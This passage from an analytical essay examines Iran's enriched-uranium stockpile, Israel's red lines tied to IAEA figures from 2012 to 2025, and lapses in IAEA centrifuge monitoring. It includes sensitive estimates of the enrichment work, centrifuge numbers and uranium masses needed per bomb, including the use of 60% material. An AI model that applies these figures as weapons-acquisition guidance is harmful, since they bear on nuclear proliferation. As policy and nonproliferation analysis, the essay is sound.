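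The type of centrifuge matters even more. With the waste still at 0.3% and 175 machines in the cascade, Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, would need eleven months, since it has produced only about 0.8 SWU a year, according to Iran Watch. The IR-2m, at 4 SWU, would need 66 days. The IR-6 would need 40 days at Iran Watch's figure of 6.6 SWU, which is higher than Goldston's 5.2. At 10 SWU, the top of Holdren's range for Iran's newest machines, it would take 26 days.

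Design figures for centrifuges can't safely replace operating data. Glaser lists the P-1, the Pakistani centrifuge that Iran's IR-1 is based on, at 2 to 3 SWU a year, around three times what Iran got from the IR-1.

Enrichment time is inversely proportional to the number of centrifuges. Iran Watch calculated that a secret plant would take 45 days to enrich enough 60% uranium for five bombs with 1,044 centrifuges, or 15 days with 3,132. The larger plant would take 153 days if it started with uranium enriched to 5%.

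Published breakout times for Iran differ so much partly because they depend on how much enrichment capacity is used. Al Majalla cites a 2024 American estimate of one to two weeks, then gives two and a half days for one weapon. Completing the 126 SWU needed for the first bomb in a week takes about seven IR-6 cascades of the kind Goldston describes, and completing it in two and a half days takes twenty. Holdren puts Iran's total enrichment capacity before the June 2025 strikes at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. On paper, that was enough to enrich the uranium for the first bomb in less than a day.

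That can't be taken literally, because operators would have had to rearrange the piping and refill the cascades, and the official estimates may include time for such steps. But it shows that by 2025 the remaining enrichment was no longer much of an obstacle, so outsiders could learn little from small changes in the breakout estimate.

A mass of uranium works better than breakout time as the trigger in a public threat. Anyone can compare 408.6 kg with a limit in kilograms. To check a breakout time, they also have to know how many working centrifuges Iran has, including any in storage or at secret sites. The IAEA lost track of centrifuge production in 2021.

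### One bomb from 20% uranium

In 2012, the debate was about Iran's 20% uranium. According to the table above, 126 kg was enough for one bomb, but experts and journalists then gave figures of about 200 to 260 kg. The Jerusalem Center's *Understanding the Current State of the Iranian Nuclear Challenge* (2013) uses 225 kg, which it attributes to the Institute for Science and International Security. Arms Control Wonk quotes the Israeli journalist Ron Ben-Yishai, who wrote that Netanyahu meant about 260 kg when he said "too late".

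Most of the gap is fluorine. The IAEA reported Iran's 20% output in kilograms of UF6, and 125 kg of uranium makes 185 kg of UF6. The rest is an allowance for uranium-235 left in the waste, UF6 that sticks to the equipment, and metal that ends up as scrap. For one significant quantity, 200 kg of UF6 allows for a loss of about 7% of the uranium-235, 225 kg allows for 18%, and 260 kg allows for 29%.

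Estimates of how much uranium a bomb needs also vary. Ben-Yishai assumed 26 to 28 kg enriched to 93%. The Jerusalem Center assumed 25 kg of weapons-grade metal, a little less than a significant quantity, but noted that critics considered 15 kg sufficient. With 15 kg and the same proportion of losses, the UF6 required falls from 225 kg to 135 kg. According to Arms Control Wonk, Iran probably already had enough 20% enriched uranium for a realistic first weapon when Netanyahu spoke.

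Iran was making 14.8 kg of 20% UF6 a month at the time, so going from 200 to 260 kg would take about four months. That difference mattered because people were arguing over whether the deadline was spring or summer.

### A convention and its critics

The IAEA plans its inspections to be thorough and frequent enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity. That quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is not based on a particular bomb, and the amount in real bombs varies widely. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 60 kg of uranium enriched to about 80%, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. That is about 48 kg of uranium-235, or nearly two significant quantities, in a crude design that fires one piece of uranium into another. An implosion weapon, which squeezes the uranium with explosives, needs less. Iran Watch assumes 16 kg of uranium metal in the finished core, the same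 amount as in a design that circulated on the nuclear black market and that Iran had access to.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should be cut by a factor of about eight, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. One significant quantity would then be about 3 kg of uranium-235, and Iran's stock in May 2025 would have counted as enough for nearly eighty bombs.

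Others object that Iran would not need to reach 90%. Lyman (2025), in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, calls the common belief that a bomb needs weapons-grade uranium "simply wrong". A weapon like the one dropped on Nagasaki, but with uranium instead of plutonium, could use 60% material, though it would need a heavier core and more explosive. He thinks it might take about twice as much uranium as at 90%. Holdren thinks it would take four times as much to produce the same explosive yield. Replacing 90% uranium with the same mass of 60% uranium would cut the yield from 10–15 kilotons to perhaps 2.5–4, which he notes is still enough to cause massive devastation.

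| Assumption | Stock (kg at 60%) | Bombs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used at 60%, full yield | 440 | 4–5 | Holdren |
| Used at 60%, Nagasaki-type | 408 | 6–7 | Lyman |
| One significant quantity each, richer waste | 440.9 | 9 | Goldston |
| One significant quantity each, simple division | 408.6 | 9.8 | IAEA reference amount |
| 16 kg finished core | 408.6 | 12 | Iran Watch |
| 20–25 kg at 93% | 440 | 11–14 | Holdren |

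If Lyman and Holdren are right, and their reasoning looks sound, Iran could skip the step that breakout time measures. It could build weapons without running any centrifuges, though the bombs would be fewer and clumsier.

Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues accept that skilled designers can build a bomb with far less than 25 kg. They still prefer the fixed significant quantity for general use, because governments have agreed on it and can apply it without knowing how good a country's weapon designers are. For uranium at different enrichment levels, they recommend another IAEA rule of thumb, the "effective kilogram", which is the mass multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Iran's 408.6 kg comes to 147 effective kilograms, or 5.9 times 25, close to Lyman's estimate for uranium used without further enrichment.

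Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, adds a practical reason for keeping the number unchanged. If the agency lowered its plutonium figure from 8 to 4 kg, the value the US Department of Energy already uses, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so member states would fight over the change. This explains well why the number hasn't changed, but it isn't evidence that the number is right. Moore acknowledges that a state able to make a bomb from less could exploit a gap in the system.

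The convention also sets a significant quantity at 75 kg of uranium-235, instead of 25 kg, for uranium enriched below 20%. Iran's 274.5 kg of uranium enriched "up to 20%" in May 2025 therefore counts as either 0.7 or 2.2 significant quantities, depending on whether it is treated as below 20%.

The amount of uranium assumed per bomb matters little for following a stockpile over time. Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium grew by 49% between February and May 2025 whether a bomb takes 42 kg or 30 kg. But if a threat is tied to the *first* bomb, the assumed amount determines whether Iran has reached the line. A government can avoid this problem by setting its line in kilograms and keeping it there, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

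### What the kilograms leave out

The enriched gas still has to be made into a weapon. The IAEA allows one to three weeks for converting highly enriched uranium compounds into finished metal parts, but it assumes that the workshops exist, that the staff have practised, and that every other part of the bomb is built and tested. Before the June 2025 strikes, estimates that included the rest of the work ranged from a few months to two years, according to Iran Watch. In May 2026, Holdren put it at a month to a year. Technicians could make the non-nuclear parts in a laboratory while the centrifuges were still running, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

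Metal production may have become the main bottleneck because American bombs destroyed the plant at Isfahan. Lyman doubts that this would delay Iran for long. A plant for a few hundred kilograms could be small, and Iran already knows how to build one.

Stockpile figures also don't show whether Iran could deliver a bomb. The New York Times reported in February 2025 that Iran was considering a crude weapon, too large for a ballistic missile, that it could build within months. The IAEA's knowledge of Iranian missile warheads comes from other sources. In 2008, its deputy director general Olli Heinonen showed diplomats documents on a warhead for the Shahab-3 missile, designed to go off 600 metres above the ground. According to the Jerusalem Center, the documents came from several member states, and Der Spiegel later traced them to a German-American intelligence operation.

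Intent is the hardest part to assess. The IAEA's method for analysing how a state could acquire bomb material expressly excludes whether the state intends to do so. According to Liechtenstein, American intelligence agencies assessed in 2025 that Iran had not begun a weapons programme but had put itself in a better position to build a bomb if it chose to.

The stockpile is still some evidence of what Iran wanted. By Goldston's count, about half of all the separative work in its enriched uranium had gone into the 60% material, which is a lot of effort if Iran meant it only as a gesture. Holdren notes that Iran's centrifuges could not have supplied its one power reactor, which needs around 150,000 SWU a year, but could have enriched uranium for at least six simple bombs a year. He suspects a mixture of motives, including a weapons option and preparation for future reactors.

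Iran could have built up such a stock to make a bomb, to be able to make one quickly, or to have something valuable to trade away in negotiations. When the 408.6 kg figure came out, Netanyahu's office called it a clear sign that Iran was "totally determined to complete its nuclear weapons program". Israel inferred that determination from the inspectors' measurement of the uranium.

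## How Israel tied its threats to the published figures

On 27 September 2012, Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a drawing of a bomb and drew a red line across it. He told the delegates that his account of Iran's progress came from public IAEA reports, not from secret information or military intelligence. "Anybody can read them," he said. "They're online" (Netanyahu 2012, *PM Netanyahu Speech to the UN General Assembly in New York*). This statement mattered more for the threat than the drawing, which got most of the attention.

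Netanyahu was right about that. The IAEA's latest report at the time, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012), was dated 30 August, and the Board had released it on 13 September. Listeners could also check his claim that Iran had doubled the number of centrifuges at Fordow within a year. The IAEA counted 2,140 there in August, and Iran had installed 1,076 of them since May, according to the Jerusalem Center. Netanyahu didn't mention that only 696 of the 2,140 were enriching uranium.

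### A line without a number

Netanyahu divided Iran's route to a bomb into three stages, in which it would accumulate enough low-enriched, then medium-enriched, then highly enriched uranium. He said Iran had finished the first stage and would finish the second by the following spring or summer, and he wanted a red line just before that point. The transcript contains no figure in kilograms, and the 70% and 90% marks on his drawing stood for shares of the enrichment work rather than weights of uranium.

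He also never said outright that Israel would attack. He called for a red line without specifying who should enforce it, and clearly hoped that Washington would. Shortly after the speech, BICOM, a British organisation that promotes understanding of Israel, wrote that he had spent weeks pressing the Obama administration to set a red line and had failed. It concluded that he was now "all but committed" to attacking Natanz and Fordow if Iran reached the red line he had set himself.

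Journalists and analysts soon supplied the weight missing from Netanyahu's UN speech. BICOM used 225 kg of 20% enriched material. The Iran Times, a newspaper for Iranians abroad, wrote in September 2013 that Netanyahu had told the UN he would not tolerate more than 250 kg, and the Belfer Center's *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?* (2013) also traced the 250 kg to the speech. The number isn't in the speech, but Netanyahu was using it himself by July 2013, when he said in an interview in CBS News' *Face the Nation transcripts July 14, 2013* (2013) that Iran had about 190 of the 250 kg.

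All these weights are of UF6. The 250 kg contain about 169 kg of uranium, which matters for comparisons with later IAEA reports.

### Seeing and targeting

Netanyahu explained why he set the red line at enrichment by comparing a nuclear weapon to gunpowder and a fuse. The gunpowder is enriched uranium, and he said Iran would need many years, thousands of centrifuges and very large plants to make enough of it. The fuse is the detonator, which he said Iran could build in perhaps less than a year in a workshop the size of a classroom. He doubted that anyone would find the workshop. He called the enrichment plants "the only nuclear installations that we can definitely see and credibly target".

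Inspectors could help Israel see what Iran was doing, but not destroy the plants. Israel's ability to do that depended partly on how deep the plants were, and it was shrinking. By August 2012, Fordow, which was built inside a mountain, had produced about a third of Iran's 20% enriched uranium. Experts thought that destroying it would take the largest bunker-busting bombs, which Israel did not have, according to The Forward's *Israel's Credibility on Line Over Iran Threats*. Ehud Barak, then the defence minister, had warned in November 2011 that within nine months it would probably be impossible to stop Iran. Those nine months were over before Netanyahu spoke. Israel's real deadline may have depended more on how well the plants were protected than on how much uranium Iran had, and outsiders could not find that deadline in an IAEA report.

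Netanyahu also argued against waiting for intelligence agencies to detect that Iran was building a bomb. He said that for more than two years they had not known Iran was building an enrichment plant under a mountain. The example also counts against his own proposal, because the IAEA's inspectors hadn't known about the plant either, and a red line based on declared uranium depends on the accuracy of Iran's declarations.

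### An outsider's forecast

The August 2012 report contained nearly everything an outsider needed to estimate when Iran would reach the line. Iran had produced 189.4 kg of UF6 enriched to 20%. It had fed 96.3 kg into a process that turns the gas into solid uranium oxide for reactor fuel, diluted 1.6 kg, and kept 91.4 kg as UF6. Production was running at about 15 kg a month. With BICOM's 225 kg as the line:

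months left = (225 − 91.4) ÷ 15 = 8.9

Counting from late August, Iran would cross the line in May 2013. If the line is set at 250 kg, Iran would take 10.6 months to reach it and would cross in early July. Both dates fit Netanyahu's "spring or summer", so his staff had probably made a similar calculation.

The starting figures were somewhat uncertain. Inspectors had verified 123.7 kg of the 189.4 kg, and the rest was Iran's estimate. The report also gives two amounts for the material fed into conversion, 96.3 kg in a table and 71.25 kg in the text, where the count stops on 12 August. It doesn't explain the difference of about 25 kg. If that material was still UF6, Iran was about seven weeks closer to the red line than the forecast implies.

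Iran's next move was a much larger uncertainty. The Jerusalem Center calculated that Iran could halve the remaining time by switching on centrifuges it was installing at Fordow, which would have brought the crossing forward to around New Year. Iran could also delay the crossing by converting more of the gas. An earlier forecast had already failed for that reason. In January 2012, Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's former head of safeguards, expected Iran to have about 250 kg by the end of the year if production continued at the same rate. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's 20% Enriched Uranium Stockpile* contrasts this with the 91.4 kg counted in August, down from 101 kg in the previous report.

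The table compares the new forecast with what the IAEA went on to report, in kilograms of UF6 enriched to 20%:

| IAEA report | Total produced | Left as UF6 | Forecast at 15 kg a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 91 | 91 |
| November 2012 | 232 | 135 | 136 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 167 | 181 |
| May 2013 | 324 | 182 | 226 |
| August 2013 | 373 | 186 | 271 |

The forecast was almost exact for three months. After that, Iran kept producing at the same pace or slightly faster, but converted more and more of the product.

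In February 2013, the Israeli Prime Minister's Office was still measuring Iran's progress against the red line. *PM Netanyahu's Office Responds to the IAEA Report* called the new report "very grave" and said it proved that Iran was making "rapid progress toward the red line". The stock had reached 167 kg, between two thirds and three quarters of the way, depending on the weight used for the line. But it had grown by 32 kg since November, compared with 44 kg in the quarter before. The statement gave no amounts in kilograms, though these were available elsewhere, for example in *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (Collina and Davenport, 2013).

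In July, Netanyahu told CBS that Iran's stock had risen to 190 kg from about 110 kg eight months before. The 190 kg was reasonable, since the IAEA had reported 182 kg in May, but eight months before the interview it had reported 135 kg. By Netanyahu's numbers, Iran was adding 10 kg a month and would reach 250 kg in six months. If the stock started at 135 kg, Iran was adding about 7 kg a month and would take nearly nine months to reach 250 kg.

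### Whether Iran was responding to the line

In the same interview, Netanyahu said that the Iranians had "taken heed" of his red line. *The Thin Red Line* (Makovsky and Tudin, 2013) quotes a senior Israeli official who had said that spring that Iran had "internalized our red line". The evidence was a dip in the stock of 20% enriched uranium that an IAEA report had shown the previous autumn.

This evidence is weak. The stock's fall from 101 to 91.4 kg appeared in the August 2012 report, which came out before Netanyahu's speech, and Iran had been converting the material since December 2011. In the first quarter after the speech, Iran converted almost none of it and the stock rose sharply.

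The later figures are stronger evidence. Iran removed about a third of its new output from the stock by converting it to oxide between November and February, about two thirds between February and May, and more than nine tenths between May and August. It converted a larger share as the stock got closer to the line. Iran said the oxide was for the research reactor in Tehran, but the Iran Times noted that the reactor already had enough fuel for years.

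The red line probably had some effect. Iran stopped just below 190 kg while running its centrifuges at full speed, which a country that wanted only reactor fuel, or only a calm summer, had no particular need to do. Iran did have other reasons to avoid a crisis in those months, including a presidential election and talks with the six powers.

### The dispute of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, told a conference in Tel Aviv that Iran had crossed Israel's red line, according to The Algemeiner's *Yadlin* (2013). Six days later, Netanyahu told his parliamentary group, without naming Yadlin, that Iran "has yet to cross the red line I presented at the United Nations", The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn’t Crossed Israel’s Nuclear Red Line* reported.

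Both men could cite the same IAEA report, which showed that Iran had produced 280 kg of UF6 enriched to 20% and had 167 kg left in that form. Every published version of the red line fell between those two amounts.

Yadlin left out the uranium that Iran had already made into reactor fuel. Of the roughly 110 kg that Iran had converted, he said, about 80 kg was still powder, which Iran could turn back into gas in around a week. Adding 80 kg to 167 kg gives 247 kg, which is more than BICOM's 225 kg and so close to 250 kg that two more months of production could easily have taken Iran past it.

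Heinonen, who also thought that reconversion would take a week, believed that Iran had found a way around the red line. He doubted that outsiders would notice if Iran reconverted the material for a secret centrifuge plant. Makovsky and Tudin report his estimate of 280 kg as a stock that excludes converted material, but this must be a mistake, because the IAEA (2013) gives 280 kg as Iran's total production, including material since converted.

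Netanyahu's forecast suggests that he meant the remaining stock all along. At 14.8 kg a month, total production would pass 225 kg by about the end of October 2012, as the Jerusalem Center pointed out. If he had been counting total production in September, he would have told the UN that Iran was a month away from the line, rather than forecasting "spring or summer."

Netanyahu was right on the terms he had set out, but Yadlin had the stronger argument about the line's purpose. Netanyahu had wanted to stop Iran before it was a few weeks or months from having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, and an extra week to turn powder back into gas makes little difference to that timeline. A more careful speech would have specified which forms of uranium counted. Because Netanyahu's did not, Iran could reduce the reported stock without giving up much of its ability to make a bomb, and two Israelis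 with access to good intelligence could disagree in public about whether the condition for Israel's threat had been met.

### What a public threshold adds

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he called such answers focal points. People settle on them because each expects the other to expect the same thing. He used the idea to explain limits in war. Two enemies can keep to a rule against poison gas without negotiating, but a rule allowing a little gas would leave them guessing how much, where and against whom.

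By this standard, a weight of uranium makes a mediocre red line, because nothing happens to UF6 at 250 kg that doesn't happen at 240 kg. But "enough for one bomb" is a natural stopping point, and 250 kg is a round number near it. That may be why reporters, arms control experts and eventually Netanyahu came to use the figure, though he had not given it in the speech.

The IAEA's reports let everyone learn at the same time that Iran had crossed a red line. If a count of 250 kg of UF6 had come only from Israeli intelligence, Iran could have denied it and other governments could have stayed noncommittal. With the number in an IAEA report, Iran would know that Israel had seen it, Israel would know that Washington had seen it, and all three would know that journalists would soon ask what happens next. BICOM noticed this within days of the speech and predicted that everyone would be watching the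 next IAEA report in November.

This publicity also made backing down more damaging. BICOM thought that Netanyahu had limited his own options and would lose credibility if Iran reached the line and he did nothing. Michael Herzog, a retired Israeli general who later became ambassador to Washington, wrote in *Beyond the Red Line* (2012) that a government whose line has been ignored has to stop the other side or let its deterrence erode. The potential damage makes the threat believable, because the other side has little reason to worry about a leader who can retreat without consequences.

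A red line also implies how far the other side can safely go. BICOM inferred that Israel would not openly attack the nuclear sites in 2012, and that it would hold off for longer if Iran stopped enriching to 20% or shrank its stock. This gave Iran a reason to comply, because a threat motivates restraint only if it implies that restraint will keep the target safe.

But a government can do a great deal without crossing a red line. The political scientists Altman and Miller found that scholars had written almost nothing about the trade-offs between different red lines in nuclear nonproliferation. They ask which weaknesses in each line a country could exploit to advance its programme while limiting the punishment. In October 2012, Herzog had listed several weaknesses in Netanyahu's line. Iran could keep producing 3.5% enriched uranium, build and fortify more sites, install better centrifuges,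 work on plutonium and prepare the other parts of a weapon, all while feeling immune to attack.

The Iran Times reported that by September 2013 Iran had 18,454 of its oldest centrifuges, almost 2,000 more than three months earlier, and about 1,000 of a newer model believed to be two to six times as fast. The additional centrifuges weakened Netanyahu's 250 kg red line. He warned on CBS that faster machines would let Iran "jump the line". The IAEA reported only once a quarter, so with enough enrichment capacity Iran could have been safely below 250 kg in one report and well past a bomb's worth by the next, although inspectors visiting the plants would probably have raised the alarm sooner.

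Herzog preferred lines that covered several parts of the programme and that Israel agreed quietly with Washington. He thought a public threat could even make Iran less likely to comply, because Iran would be humiliated in front of the world. Twelve years later, JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), a report by an American think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, recommended a public but "not overly precise" red line, backed by a record of military action. Both proposals would make it harder for Iran to stop just short of a line. They would also prevent third countries from checking whether an attack followed from the stated terms, and the IAEA's figures were attractive mainly because they allowed that check.

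### From zero to 60%

On 1 October 2013, Netanyahu returned to the UN and said that Iran had been "very careful not to cross that line" but wanted to be able to race across it at a time of its choosing (Netanyahu, 2013, *PM Netanyahu addresses UN General Assembly*). He also demanded that, under any settlement, Iran stop all enrichment, ship out its enriched uranium, dismantle Fordow and its advanced centrifuges, and stop work on its heavy-water reactor at Arak.

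An interim deal between Iran and the six powers followed on 24 November. Under its terms, Iran stopped enriching above 5% and got rid of its 20% UF6. The IAEA (2014) reported 160.6 kg left in February 2014 and, in a later report (IAEA, 2014), none by September. Netanyahu nevertheless called the deal a "historic mistake". The Belfer Center article argued that by his own measure he should have welcomed it, since it would soon eliminate the stock he had singled out at the UN.

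The criticism is partly fair. A red line sets out when a government will use force, but doesn't commit it to lifting sanctions as soon as the other side stays below the line. Netanyahu could threaten war at 250 kg and still want much more from a peace agreement without contradicting himself. But he had told the UN in 2012 that a line on enrichment was the way to prevent a bomb peacefully, and he stopped judging Iran by the stockpile figure when it fell to zero.

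The later thresholds are harder to pin down. From the JCPOA onwards, the IAEA gave weights of uranium and no longer of UF6, and Israeli leaders mostly spoke of enrichment levels or of the whole programme:

| Date | IAEA figure | Israeli statement | Israeli action |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to mid-2019 | Enriched uranium within the JCPOA limits | Netanyahu says in April 2018 that captured documents prove Iran lied about past weapons work | Agents take the documents from a warehouse in Tehran |
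| September 2021 | 10 kg at 60% | Prime Minister Naftali Bennett tells the UN that "all red lines have been crossed" | None announced; Iran had blamed Israel for an explosion at Natanz in April |
| February 2023 | 87.5 kg at 60%; particles of up to 83.7% at Fordow | No public threshold in kilograms | No open attack on the enrichment plants |
| May 2023 | 114.1 kg at 60% | Israel reportedly warns allies that going above 60% could trigger a strike | No open attack on the enrichment plants |
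| October 2024 | 182.3 kg at 60% | Netanyahu later says that air strikes hit part of the nuclear programme | Israel bombs air defences and missile sites after an Iranian missile attack |
| May 2025 | 408.6 kg at 60% | Netanyahu's office says Iran is determined to complete a weapons programme | Attack on the nuclear sites on 13 June |

During the JCPOA years, the published figures did not help Israel's case, because inspectors kept finding that Iran's enriched uranium was within the limits. Netanyahu turned instead to documents that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran. They concerned weapons research mostly from before 2004, and Israel, not the IAEA, had collected them. To believe him, outsiders had to trust both the documents and his reading of them.

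Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, a few days after the explosion at Natanz. Whether Bennett was right that Iran had crossed all red lines depends on which line he meant. In September 2021, Iran had 84.3 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, equivalent to about 125 kg of UF6, or about half of the 250 kg in the 2012 line. But Herzog had understood that line to also ban any enrichment above 20%. If he was right, Iran crossed it on the first day it produced 60% material. The transcript of Netanyahu's speech doesn't mention this ban, although it fits his purpose of keeping Iran out of the final stage.

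Inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% in samples taken at Fordow in January 2023, a finding that tested a threshold based on enrichment level. Iran said the particles came from unintended fluctuations while it was changing how it ran its centrifuges. The IAEA found no sign that Iran had collected uranium at that level, and in May it reported that what it knew was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation. It had used nearly the same words in August 2012 about particles enriched above 20% at Fordow. In that case, inspectors had measured the contents of the product cylinder at 19.2%.

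A few particles on a swab can reveal secret enrichment, but inspectors can learn little from them about how much uranium a plant has made. A government that threatens to attack at "anything above 60%" therefore has to decide whether it means traces or a cylinder of product. A threshold in kilograms avoids this problem because the particles weigh practically nothing.

Axios reported in May 2023 that Israel had told the United States and several European governments that enrichment above 60% could lead to an Israeli strike. Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, was somewhat vaguer in public that month, saying that enriching to 90% would be a grave mistake and could "ignite the region". The reported warning was easier to check than most Israeli statements after 2013, and by Schelling's reasoning 60%, which Iran had already announced as its ceiling, was a better place to draw a line than 250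 kg. But Israel hadn't published the warning, so Iran could not be certain of the terms and Israel could abandon them without explanation.

### Whether the figures constrained Israel

If the IAEA's figures constrained Israel, we would expect a published number to have sometimes led its leaders to say or do things they would rather have avoided. If the leaders used the figures only to illustrate their case, we would expect them to have cited the figures that supported it and ignored the rest.

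Netanyahu's denial in April 2013 that Iran had crossed his red line is good evidence that tying a threat to the IAEA's figures limited what he could claim. He had spent years arguing that the world was underestimating Iran, so it would have suited his message to agree with the respected former intelligence chief who said Iran had already crossed the line. But agreeing would also have forced him to either attack Iran or admit that the line was a bluff. The IAEA's figure of 167 kg let him say truthfully that Iran had not yet reached the line.

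It is less clear that the number kept Israel from attacking. Giora Eiland, a former national security adviser, told The Forward that American pressure had forced Israel to drop its plan to strike, and Western diplomats doubted that Israel alone could do much damage to the fortified sites. Israel didn't attack while Iran's uranium stock was below the red line, but it might have held off even if the stock had crossed it.

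A clearer test came in March 2022, when the IAEA reported 182.1 kg of uranium enriched to 20%. In the old unit, that is about 269 kg of UF6, which exceeds even the highest figure Netanyahu had given for the red line. Iran also had 33.2 kg enriched to 60%. Israel did not openly attack the enrichment plants, and its government drew little attention to the crossing. Bennett was prime minister by then, and a new government isn't strictly bound by its predecessor's red line. The line also mattered much less once Iran had 60% material. Still, an Iranian official who had been watching the 250 kg threshold since 2012 would have learned that Iran could cross it without an open Israeli attack on its enrichment plants.

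Israel did not accept the agency's judgement when it was unwelcome. After the IAEA reported that it had no further questions for the time being about the uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, Netanyahu accused it in June 2023 of capitulating to Iranian pressure. He was disputing the agency's interpretation of its findings, not its measurement of the stock. Israeli leaders seem to have regarded the measurements as reliable throughout, whatever they thought of the agency.

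By spring 2025, the 408.6 kg figure strongly supported Israel's case, but Israel had no published red line to compare it with. In April, Netanyahu said that an acceptable deal would have to dismantle Iran's entire enrichment programme, a condition Iran had not met at any time since 2007. As far as the IAEA could tell, Iran had never accumulated uranium enriched above 60%, the level in the reported warning of 2023. When Israel attacked on 13 June, other governments could check how much uranium Iran had, but not whether it had crossed an Israeli red line, because nobody outside the Israeli government knew where the line was.

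## What inspectors lost sight of in 2021 and 2022

Between February 2021 and June 2022, the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and where they went. Its uranium figures stayed good, and those for 60% uranium improved. A red line set in kilograms covers only the uranium. But Netanyahu drew his line at enrichment in 2012 because Israel could see and target the enrichment plants, and that reasoning holds only if Iran has no hidden ones.

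### Why a gap cannot simply be filled later

Inspectors can restore continuity of knowledge for a cylinder of uranium by measuring it again, but recounting centrifuge parts doesn't help in the same way. An inspector who finds 500 rotor tubes (the cylinders that spin inside centrifuges) in a storeroom learns that Iran has at least 500. To conclude that there are no others, she has to know how many the workshop has made since the last count and what became of them:

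expected stock = last verified stock + parts made − parts used or scrapped

Inspectors use footage from a camera in the workshop to count the parts made there. If the camera was off for a month, they have only the number Iran declares for that month. The count in the storeroom will match that number as long as Iran stores as many tubes as it declared.

Inspectors could in principle check the number of rotor tubes against the amount of carbon fibre used to make them, much as they account for a plant's uranium. But on 15 February 2021, eight days before the monitoring stopped, the IAEA found that Iran was making tubes from carbon fibre that was not under continuous surveillance.

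### February 2021: recordings under seal

Until then, the inspectors knew Iran's nuclear program in detail. They knew it had taken 97 IR-1 centrifuges out of storage that quarter to replace broken ones, and had 131.4 tonnes of heavy water. They had checked Iran's declarations of rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints in some rotors, against the items themselves. Under the Additional Protocol, they had visited every site they needed to.

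A new Iranian law required the government to stop all inspections that went beyond the safeguards agreement. *Part 3* of the United States Institute of Peace's Iran Primer describes Iran's withholding of camera footage as retaliation for the November 2020 killing of a leading nuclear scientist, reportedly by Israel.

Grossi agreed a stopgap in Tehran on 21 February. The cameras and other JCPOA equipment would keep running for up to three months, and the recordings would stay under seal in Iran. Iran would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions as part of a return to the deal. The Arms Control Association reported that the two sides did not publish the technical annex, so outsiders could not judge exactly what the stopgap covered.

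From 23 February 2021, inspectors could no longer see what was happening in the centrifuge workshops. They might find out later from camera recordings, but even that was uncertain. On 24 May, Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement by a month. Four days later, Iran wrote that it had decided not to extend it but would keep the recordings for up to a month. According to the IAEA, the month ended on 24 June without a reply to Grossi's letter asking what would happen next. Iranian officials indicated informally that the cameras were still running.

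The equipment also needed servicing at least every three months, the agency's limit for devices that do not regularly send data to Vienna. The IAEA put the deadline at around 24 August 2021, but inspectors did not get to the equipment until 20 September, after another visit by Grossi.

Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, argued in IRNA's *AEOI spox* (2022) that complaints about poor monitoring had no legal basis, because the missing measures belonged to the nuclear deal. His argument was reasonable for the cameras, but Iran had also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, a rule that obliges a state to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Without it, Iran could claim that it had to declare a plant only shortly before bringing in uranium. Grossi replied that the rule was part of Iran's safeguards arrangements and that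 Iran could not suspend it unilaterally. Iran later told the agency that it had no plans for a new facility in the near future.

### The Karaj workshop

One day before the storage arrangement lapsed, an explosion hit a workshop that made rotor tubes and bellows at Karaj, northwest of Tehran. Iran first suggested that it had foiled a sabotage plot, but satellite images later showed pieces of the roof missing, according to Bloomberg's *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021). Iran blamed Israel, but nobody claimed responsibility. Israel National News cited a New York Times report that the workshop was on an Israeli list of targets.

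Iran took down all four of the agency's cameras and did not show them to inspectors for ten weeks. On 4 September, inspectors found one camera destroyed, one badly damaged and two apparently intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing from the wreckage. Inspectors sealed the storage media from the other three without examining them, so they could not tell whether the recordings were readable.

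Iran agreed on 12 September to let inspectors service the equipment, but the IAEA reported that Iran refused to let them into the Karaj workshop on 26 September. They had come to install new cameras or, if the workshop was still under repair, to confirm that production had not restarted. In November, the agency was still complaining that the missing cameras were "seriously affecting" its ability to restore the record, according to Euronews (2021).

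On 15 December, Iran and the IAEA agreed that new cameras would be installed at Karaj before the end of the month. According to the IAEA's report, Iranian security and judicial officials would first examine a sample camera in the presence of inspectors. ISNA's *Iran voluntarily allows IAEA to replace its damaged cameras with new ones* (2021) attributed Iran's agreement partly to the completion of security checks on the old cameras. Iran may have suspected that the cameras had helped the attackers, or it may have used the investigation as an excuse to delay. By then, Karaj had gone about six months without a working IAEA camera.

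The agency could not rule out that Iran had made parts there during those months. According to the PIR Center, a Russian research organisation, Grossi saw reason to believe that centrifuges newly installed at Fordow came from Karaj. That would fit with secret production during the gap, but Iran could also have made the parts before the explosion.

In January 2022, Iran announced that it would make the parts in Isfahan instead of Karaj, according to a Reuters report carried by Sawt Beirut International. It moved the Karaj machines to Natanz, leaving the new cameras at Karaj with little to film. The machines initially stood idle at Natanz under IAEA seal. Inspectors installed cameras at the new workshop in Isfahan, but the International Crisis Group noted that the agency could not confirm whether production had begun there, because it had no access to the recordings.

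If Israel attacked Karaj, the attack probably set back Iran's centrifuge production for a while, but it also deprived the IAEA of part of the only independent record of that production.

### June 2022: the cameras come down

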